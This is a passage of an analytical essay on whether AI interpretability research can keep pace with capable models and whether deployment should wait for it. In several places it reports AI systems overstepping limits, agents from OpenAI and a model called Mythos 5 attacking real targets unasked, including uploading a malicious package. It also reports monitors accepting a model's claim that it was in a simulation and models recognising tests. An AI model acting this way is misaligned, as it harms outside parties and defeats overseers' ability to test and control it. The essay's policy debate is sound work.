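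The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One reader might call that one theme, and another might call it three. Cammarata calls many such mixtures "recursive generalization". For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" later came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. He describes the audit as preliminary and the essay as a working hypothesis, and says he kept the figure partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

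The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. This commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from outside Goodfire, and some exists.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. This supports part of Cammarata's claim with a different method, but it doesn't test the 90% figure.

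*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tested how many neurons a model needs. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small feed-forward networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those networks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers concede that some neurons have unrelated functions.

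That result comes from one model. In a reply by little-known researchers, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
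|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Across the Gemma 3 models, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold while the share needed for a full account of one token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, so the number needed grew about 20-fold. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a full account of one token in the largest model would involve 286,000 of them. An explanation of one particular answer could be far shorter, since most of those neurons may have little to do with it.

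The same critics point out that Goodfire's test left one always-active part of the model untouched. When they counted it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% in the original result. They plan a labelling study to test the 90% claim. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on models with secret architectures, and notes that the field set out to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's label may be accurate on ordinary text and still leave out what the neuron does in an unusual attack.

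Clean neurons would not eliminate superposition entirely, either. A language model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions they write in must overlap. Probes and verbalizers that read the residual stream would still pick up mixtures of different neurons' outputs.

### Whether AI agents can close the gap

Amodei worried that models as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready. The same progress also gives the field more capable researchers, because AI agents can run experiments in parallel and label neurons without tiring.

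The companion paper has some of the best measurements of how well agents describe neurons. Agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is a fairly easy comparison, since text that activates a Colorado neuron is easier to tell apart from random text than from text that activates a Utah neuron.

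In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values estimated from its description. Tigges and colleagues report that this reversed 73% of the repairable damage. The description therefore captures much of the neuron's behaviour, but errors of that size could add up across a circuit with many neurons.

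Labelling should keep pace with larger models reasonably well, because the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Interactions are harder to keep up with, because when the number of neurons needed per token rises 20-fold, the number of possible pairs rises about 400-fold. Agents would need a good way to decide which interactions to examine, and if they chose badly they could miss the mechanism they were looking for.

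AI agents have already outperformed people at a related kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used its benchmark scores to improve the next attempt. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also held on a benchmark the agents had not used and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

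In that experiment, a benchmark showed the agents whether each attempt had worked. Predicting when a neuron fires provides similar feedback, so progress there could be fast. Looking for an unknown fault usually provides no such feedback, because nobody can check the answer until the fault appears. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks like this, where flawed human judgement lets their mistakes go unnoticed.

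The results on finding faults are weaker so far. The AuditBench agent sometimes failed to use good evidence, and interpretability tools did not help Opus 4.8 predict the effects of editing a prompt. An agent may also share the blind spots of the model it examines, as Anthropic's monitors did when they accepted Mythos 5's view that its surroundings were simulated.

Developers could test whether the gap is closing by planting the same kinds of fault in each new generation of models and having that generation's agents look for them, with and without access to activations. If the detection rate held steady or rose as the models became more capable, automation would be keeping up. Comparing the detection rates with and without access would show how much interpretability contributed.

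## The argument that deployment should wait

Auditors can miss serious faults, and nobody knows whether interpretability will catch up with more capable models. Some people conclude that developers should hold back very capable systems until researchers understand them better. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Tests of behaviour cannot rule out faults that appear only outside the tests.
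2. Only knowledge of what happens inside a model could rule out such faults.
3. Nobody has that knowledge.
4. In a very capable system, some of these faults could do harm that nobody could undo.
5. Nobody should deploy a system that might have a fault of that kind.

Therefore, nobody should deploy very capable systems yet.

Advocates often leave premise 5 unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The premise is a judgement about how much risk to accept, so research on models cannot settle it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) openly defend a version of it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that the nuclear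 industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

Premise 4 restricts the argument to systems that could do irreversible harm. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage can reopen the application and pay compensation, so the argument gives it no reason to delay deploying its loan model, although the law might give it one.

### Who denies which premise

Few people deny that behavioural tests can miss faults, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos 5. Amodei considers behaviour especially poor evidence about deception. He compares testing for deception this way to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which can be informative but is obviously unreliable.

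Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject premise 2 if "knowledge of what happens inside" means a list of mechanisms. If they are right, developers who wait for such a list are waiting for the wrong thing. But a researcher can study a network from the top down, as Hendrycks recommends, and still look at its activations. Nanda's doubts are a stronger objection to the argument. If interpretability cannot reliably show that deception is absent, waiting may still never provide the assurance developers wanted, even if premise 2 is true.

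Premise 3 has had one prominent opponent, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023, the firm told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque models. Nanda responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated the claim to the US Senate, later acknowledged that it wasn't true. This account comes from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. AI companies now concede that the problem remains, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

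Yudkowsky gives interpretability some credit. Language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that when a small Llama model made this mistake, some of its strongest activations were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In dates and Bible verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for those two, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

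Premise 4 covers the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that nothing could prove this prediction wrong. The objection has some force, because Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure, and no experiment on a weaker system could refute that. But a danger can be hard to test and still be serious, and milder forms of this one have already been observed. OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 both attacked real targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

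Amodei accepts much of the argument but rejects its conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. The point about rivals is harder to dismiss, because the world runs much the same risk if one developer holds back a system and another releases something similar. But this is an objection only to waiting unilaterally. Betz (2026) reported on December 7, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei would support a pause if it were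 verifiable and included China.

### Waiting for full understanding of any model

The most demanding version of the argument would hold back every model, whatever its use, until people fully understood it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate full understanding with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained the exact meaning of every number in the program. The If Anyone Builds It website puts interpretability at less than a thousandth of that level, though this figure is admittedly not calculated.

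Even the best-known advocates of waiting don't demand full understanding before every release. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website, would let anyone train small models without oversight. Scher and colleagues want people to keep using today's AI. The legal requirement that Amodei mentions for mortgages applies to models of any size, but a lender can meet it by explaining a decision, which is much easier than explaining the network. Critics who attack the demand for full understanding are therefore mostly attacking a position that these advocates do not hold.

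### Waiting above a level of capability

The advocates are mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that building it with current techniques and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI" would lead to human extinction. They want governments to forbid building it as well as deploying it. Extending the argument to building is sensible, because a rule about releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The model behind most of that attack was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

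Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That makes premise 4 true by definition and moves the dispute to which systems qualify. Nobody can tell in advance, so the treaty relies on the amount of computation used in training, measured in basic arithmetic operations (FLOP):

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
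|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports it in advance and inspectors may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Scher and colleagues use the same main limits. They estimate that training DeepSeek R1, now an old model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit for new models. The ban would thus leave a safety margin by stopping the training of systems much weaker than superintelligence. Computation is a rough measure of capability, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount. A technical body would therefore have the power to test new models and adjust the limits, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal.

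Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute, a non-profit, launched the statement on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

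Neither condition mentions interpretability. Scientists could in principle reach a consensus on other evidence, so one can accept the statement and still deny premise 2. The statement also requires public support, which the argument does not, since a system could be safe and still unwelcome. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, cites a US poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The institute released the poll alongside the statement and campaigns for that outcome, so the figure deserves some caution.

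One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denies that this is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description is generous, since the text uses the word "prohibition", but the prohibition could end if its conditions were met.

Amodei also draws a line at very capable systems, though a much less definite one. He wrote in 2025 that the autonomy of AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would make it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". That standard is easy to meet, since researchers already know something about how models add numbers or plan rhymes, and he doesn't specify in that sentence how much knowledge would be enough. He regards understanding as a matter of degree, with each advance improving the chance of a good outcome.

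### Slowing down to buy time

If understanding is a matter of degree, a developer can give researchers more time without waiting for them to finish. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked only for "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that news of the Hugging Face attack then alarmed many people who were debating whether to use that option.

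Amodei was one of those who changed their minds. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He still thinks the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because models then could not act as coherent agents. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, attributes this change to two developments: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

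Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also describes an experimental rule that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Both steps slow development, but neither depends on how well anyone understands a model. A developer could take them without accepting premise 5, because safety researchers would use the time well.

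### Spending a technological lead

A developer that slows down may lose its position to a rival. Amodei's 2025 essay proposes a way to avoid this. The United States would use export controls to keep advanced chips from China, which would slow Chinese developers and widen the American lead. Democratic countries could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If American developers were 18 months ahead of their nearest Chinese rival, for example, they could wait 12 months and still be six months ahead.

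Amodei thought that well-enforced controls could produce a lead of one or two years. Without a lead, he expected competitive pressure to make any slowdown essentially impossible. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries are evenly matched, it is rational for both to keep pushing ahead. Anthropic has since called for policies that would give democracies a "commanding lead by 2028".

The "MRI for AI" that Amodei is betting on would arrive in 2030 at the earliest, and he feared that very powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If powerful AI arrived in 2027, even a full two-year delay would end in 2029, before the MRI was ready. The delay could still allow useful partial progress, which is all that his view of understanding requires, but it would probably not produce a reliable diagnostic tool unless research sped up.

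China may also be too close behind for American developers to wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's recent estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. If every American developer had matched Anthropic's six-week delay, the country would have lost 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead. Not all of them have done so. American companies are only a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone loses some of its lead over its American competitors, while the country's lead over China stays much the same.

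Amodei saw this difficulty in 2025, when he doubted that even companies within democratic countries could agree to slow down, and compared resisting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible. By 2026, he was writing that measures such as transparency laws and export controls were "not enough". He now wants legislation that would set the pace for the whole industry, and cooperation with China on safety while the export controls stay in place. China may not agree to limit its AI while the United States restricts its access to chips. MIRI instead proposes that the two countries jointly lead a halt, and accepts that the United States would give up its advantage.

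Anthropic's commercial interests are another reason for caution. Export controls handicap its Chinese competitors, and the idea that a careful company should stay in front suits Anthropic, which is near the front. Amodei openly wrote in his 2025 essay that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. His second essay on pacing appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Quartz described an earlier warning of his as coming "from a podium built out of venture capital".

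A financial interest doesn't make the reasoning wrong, and some of Anthropic's actions cost it money. Delaying a new model by six weeks is expensive in a close race, but supporting export controls is not, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity. The interest matters most where outsiders have to take the company's word. In a passage that Ball quotes, Amodei concedes that even in reports of hundreds of pages "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has begun to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, which partly remedies this.

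### Whether the wait would ever end

Researchers do not agree on what full understanding means, so a demand for it has no clear end point. Sharkey and colleagues would accept knowledge that serves practical aims such as prediction, whereas the Deep Blue standard requires knowing what every number means. In 2025, Amodei opposed legally requiring "brain scans" of models because it wasn't clear what such a law should require of companies.

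Estimates of progress are also imprecise. The If Anyone Builds It website offers a guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI, a hundredfold range. Even at the optimistic end, a field that had taken ten years to get that far would need another 490 at the same pace.

Defenders of waiting reply that the pace is a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that, in early 2025, interpretability received about 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable, and they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. They also point out that each generation of models is much more complex than the last. A halt in training would at least give researchers a fixed set of models to study. This is a better reason for halting development than for delaying a release, because developers can keep training the next,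 more complex model during a delay. But the draft treaty makes the halt compulsory and leaves contributions to interpretability research voluntary, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone would use the time well.

They also reply that the wait depends on safety, not on full understanding. Scher and colleagues want a halt for as long as it takes to solve critical alignment problems, "potentially decades". The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a consensus among scientists but does not specify who would judge whether one exists. MIRI's agreement gives the decision to a council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by unanimous consent. Either country could therefore keep the main restrictions in force after the scientific problems were solved. Either could also leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. These replies answer the objection that the wait can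 never end, but its length would still depend on politics.

### Whether other evidence could be enough

The argument is weaker than it looks because premises 2 and 5 both depend on what it means to "rule out" a fault. If it means being certain there is no fault, premise 2 is plausible, since no number of tests can provide certainty, but premise 5 would forbid almost any powerful technology. If it means making a fault very unlikely, premise 5 is reasonable, but developers may be able to do that without understanding a model's internals. Doctors prescribe many drugs on the evidence of trials alone. A developer could combine tests, monitors, experience with earlier models and limits on what a model is allowed to do.

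The defenders' best answer concerns how unlikely the fault would have to be. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of a catastrophic act on each run. The chance of seeing no such act in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a developer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p* needs:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*p*

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the tests must resemble real use, and the model must not behave differently when it recognises a test. Millions more runs of Anthropic's existing tests might not have exposed Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, although these were so common in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise that a few dozen runs of the right test would have been enough.

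This answer supports premise 1 better than premise 2. It shows that tests alone are weak evidence against rare or unforeseen catastrophes, but interpretability tools also miss faults, and nobody has shown that they can establish a rate of one in a million either. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that reading an AI's thoughts would not be a full solution, because people would still have to change what they found. These limits strengthen Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a halt, but they are a problem for anyone who hopes that interpretability will end the wait.

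For present models, the most promising alternative is to challenge premise 4 by keeping a model away from anything it could irreversibly damage. A developer can restrict its access, require human approval for its actions and shut it down. If these restrictions hold, the argument for waiting no longer applies, however little anyone understands the model. They did not hold for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, or for Mythos 5 when it uploaded its malicious package to PyPI.

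## The argument that explainability should improve during deployment

Supporters of the progressive view argue that a developer has less reason to wait if it can prevent a model from causing irreversible harm, because it can keep learning how the model works while people use it. They hold that understanding comes in degrees, that each advance lets developers find and fix more faults, and that a model's uses should expand as people understand it better.

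Amodei writes that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since every advance improves people's ability to look inside models and diagnose their problems. He also says that companies avoid language models in many financial and safety-critical jobs because they cannot set firm limits on a model's behaviour, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He suggests that better interpretability could let them set tighter limits and give models more of this work. A bank might first let a model summarise loan applications, then let it recommend decisions once staff had a reliable way to check for bias.

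Accepting this argument doesn't require releasing every model. Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and is very concerned about deploying the most capable systems if interpretability falls behind.

### Altman's answer in Geneva

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had to defend the view that explainability should improve during deployment at a summit in Geneva on May 30, 2024. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed him by video shortly after OpenAI had begun training its next model. Thompson recalled Altman once saying that understanding what happens inside a model would make him much less worried about AI, and asked whether OpenAI had solved that problem.

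According to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman told Thompson, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." Thompson asked, "isn't that an argument to not keep releasing new, more powerful models?" Altman answered that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, yet people know that he can follow rules and can ask him to explain his thinking. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

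The transcript is machine-generated, but Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* gives the question and Altman's admission in the same words. The headline overstates his admission. He conceded that OpenAI could not explain its models at the level of neurons, but claimed to know a good deal about how they behave.

Later in the interview, Altman undercut his own comparison by calling it a mistake to assume that models think like humans or have the same limitations. He said he tries to think of AI as "an alien intelligence". If he is right, experience with people who follow rules and explain themselves is a poor guide to models that appear to do the same. His claim about behaviour was also easier to defend for the chatbots of 2024 than it is for agents. OpenAI did not expect its agents to attack Hugging Face, and Anthropic's audit had not revealed how far Claude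 Mythos 5 would go.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used cases like these to argue that testing medical AI carefully matters more than explaining how it works.

He also pointed out that plausible explanations have led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants taking beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer and died more often than the control group. London called a blanket preference for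 simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", because some patients would go undiagnosed.

One of his examples can support either side. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London replied that the network had correctly predicted who would die under existing treatment, and would mislead a hospital only if the hospital used it to decide who needed intensive care. But the hospital could not have learned of this danger from the accuracy score alone. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* reverses London's charge, suggesting that preferring accurate but opaque systems may itself be a lethal prejudice.

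The comparison with drugs is also weaker for language models than for a program that reads scans. A lithium tablet contains the same compound every time, whereas developers often retrain a model or change its instructions. In a good drug trial, patients don't know which treatment they are getting, because their expectations could affect the result. Developers similarly try to make safety tests look like ordinary use, but models increasingly detect the tests.

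London's conditions partly answer this objection. He would restrict each system to tasks on which researchers had shown it to be accurate, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. A bank could approve a loan model the same way and repeat the trial after each change. But a general-purpose model has no list of approved tasks, and people will use it for tasks that nobody has tested. The drug analogy therefore supports releasing an unexplained model for particular uses, but gives little support to releasing it for general use.

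A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against opaque medical algorithms that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Trusting people without scanning their brains

Philosophers have made a more careful version of Altman's comparison with the brain. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that people demand more transparency of algorithms than of one another. A loan officer who explains a refusal gives a reason or two but doesn't describe the mental processes behind the decision. Those processes may include a reaction to the applicant's clothes, and the officer may not be aware of them. People often misjudge their own motives and then invent plausible reasons.

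Zerilli and colleagues criticize, among other things, a 2018 report by a committee of the UK House of Lords. The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It said this might mean delaying some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues fear that such a rule would keep useful systems out of the fields that would benefit most, and leave decisions to people who could not meet the same standard.

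They would instead ask an algorithm for the kinds of reasons people give, such as which factors mattered and what would have changed the outcome. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate if they had done 10% or less of their driving at night. A bank can get such reasons by comparing the model's decisions on paired applications, without examining its activations.

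This answer is good for an applicant who wants a reason, but less useful to a bank that wants to predict how its model will treat unfamiliar cases. Long experience with human psychology often lets an employer judge how an honest accountant will treat a new client. Experience is a worse guide to a model. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, usually misread a short function until researchers renamed two of the function's inputs, and few employers would think to check whether such names matter.

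People can also be held to account. A loan officer who discriminates may lose their job, and that risk deters others. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist to counter bad motives, and that machines have none. That reply was reasonable for the decision tools of 2019, but it is much less convincing for agents that were rewarded for cheating during training. The bank and the developer remain answerable for what a model does, but they can correct only the faults they know about.

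Models and loan officers also differ in scale, because one model can repeat the same bias in every branch of every bank that uses it, whereas loan officers' prejudices vary. Zerilli and colleagues answer that higher stakes justify stricter standards for people and machines alike. By that reasoning, a widely used model should meet stricter standards, which is much of what their critics want.

Another practical reason to expect fuller explanations from machines is that engineers can inspect and redesign them. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after an automatic system pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to one faulty sensor. An explanation in terms of reasons would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high, which is accurate but doesn't tell engineers what to fix. They needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor.

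### Faults that appear in use

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing systems and learning from the results "iterative deployment". Altman defended it in Geneva by saying "society does not work on a whiteboard in theory". People change how they work when they get a new tool, and developers then change the tool, so neither can plan everything in advance. His best evidence is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched as a "low-key research preview" without expecting the enormous response. The model it used had already been available for about eight months.

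Altman was talking about changes in the economy and society. The claim that deployment reveals hidden faults in a model goes further, but it is sometimes true. Users could see that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, and OpenAI changed it. Ordinary use also gives researchers puzzling behaviour to investigate, such as Gemma's misreading of the function.

However, a developer learns from a failure only if someone notices it. Sycophancy was conspicuous because many people saw it for themselves. An applicant for a loan sees one decision, with a plausible reason attached. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for applicants from minority religions amounted to 3.7 percentage points, which no individual applicant could detect. Suppose a bank compared approval rates in two equally large groups, with about half of the applicants approved. The standard error of the difference would be:

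standard error = √(0.5 / *n*), where *n* is the number of applicants in each group

The bank would need about 1,460 decisions in each group for a gap of 3.7 points to be twice the standard error. Even then, differences in the applicants' finances might explain the gap. A model that deliberately concealed sabotage would be even harder to catch, since better concealment would leave fewer signs of it in the model's record.

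The failure must also be recoverable. A bank can reopen an application and a developer can shut down its own service, but nobody can recall published weights or malicious code that an agent has spread to other systems.

Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that these are reasons to choose the early uses carefully and to build in checks for failures. The bank could rerun a random sample of each week's applications with the applicant's religion changed, and reconsider any decision that came out differently. This is a sound reply, but it makes the benefit depend on the checks, since a bank that deployed the same model without them might learn almost nothing from a year of use.

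### Trust based on tested performance

If a bank can measure what its model does, it may not need to know how the model does it. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defends a strong version of this idea. Trust, in Shen's account, is always trust to do something in particular, which he sets out in a "contract". The contract specifies the inputs the model will receive, the tasks that measure its behaviour on them, and a rule for what counts as success. The model's trustworthiness is then a conditional probability:

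trustworthiness = P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

For the loan model, the inputs might be next year's applications. The tasks would measure how well the model predicts defaults and how much its approval rates differ between religions, and success would mean staying within a chosen limit on both. The bank can estimate the result directly by running the model on similar applications if it has plenty of them, but otherwise it has to rely on less direct evidence. Shen concludes that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for judging its trustworthiness, and that interpretability is neither. He notes that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

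The philosopher Maya Krishnan reaches a similar position by questioning the demand for interpretability. According to the summary of her argument in *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), people who call for interpretable AI rarely specify whether they want to understand a prediction, the process that produced it, or the justification for it. She argues that explaining what caused a neural network's answer does not justify the answer, just as describing a person's firing neurons does not justify theirs. Krishnan sees interpretability as a means to ends such as fairness, and recommends pursuing those ends by any method that works. She does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

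The loan decisions show why causes still matter. An applicant's high debt may justify a refusal even if the model would have approved the same application without the mention of religion. In that case, the applicant has received a valid justification and still suffered discrimination. The bank can discover this with paired applications, as Krishnan could reply, but that test reveals a cause of the decision.

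Shen's claim that running the model is sufficient is harder to defend for agents. He treats an AI as a deterministic function, so the same input and random seed always give the same output. But if a safety test contains signs that it is a test, the input differs from what the model would receive in the real situation, so a deterministic model could pass every such test and still misbehave in use. Developers can reduce the problem by replaying recorded conversations, although once an agent does something new, they have to simulate how the world would respond.

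Shen accepts that interpretability can help when the contract is incomplete, and can reduce the amount of test data needed. Contracts for general-purpose agents are nearly always incomplete. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 before release, for example, left out the kind of exercise in which it later attacked real targets. Tested performance is strong evidence for a loan model with a narrow job, but much weaker evidence for an agent that may meet situations nobody has specified.

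### Building models that people can understand

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers can often use models whose workings people can follow from the start, and should do so instead of trusting an opaque model or trying to explain it afterwards. She points out that if an added explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, nobody can tell whether it is wrong in a particular case.

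The usual objection is that simpler models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth where the data already come as meaningful quantities, such as age or income. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules is about as accurate. That model predicts an arrest within two years for:

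- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

A judge can see these rules and object to them, for instance because they take sex into account. The short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

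Rudin's argument applies to the bank. In an interview for AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she includes loan decisions among the problems where the data are often too noisy for a complex model to outperform a simple one. The bank could use a language model to extract incomes and debts from documents, then apply a short set of rules to decide. Refused applicants would receive the actual reason. The language model could still misread a bank statement, but staff can check a figure against the document more easily than they can check a judgement.

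But no short set of rules can write software or hold a conversation. Rudin says in the same interview that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. She accepts opaque models where errors matter little or a person can correct the output, such as when software outlines organs on a medical image.

The company Guide Labs published one attempt in the same month as that interview. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that learned labelled concepts as part of its training. A layer just before the output splits the score for each possible token into a sum:

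token score = contributions of labelled concepts + contribution of everything else

Suppose a model gives the token for refusing a loan a score of 5, of which 2 comes from heavy debt, 1.2 from religion and 1.8 from everything else, and gives the token for approval a score of 4. Removing religion's contribution lowers the refusal score to 3.8, so approval now scores higher, as long as its own score doesn't change. For an ordinary model, researchers would have to estimate these contributions after training.

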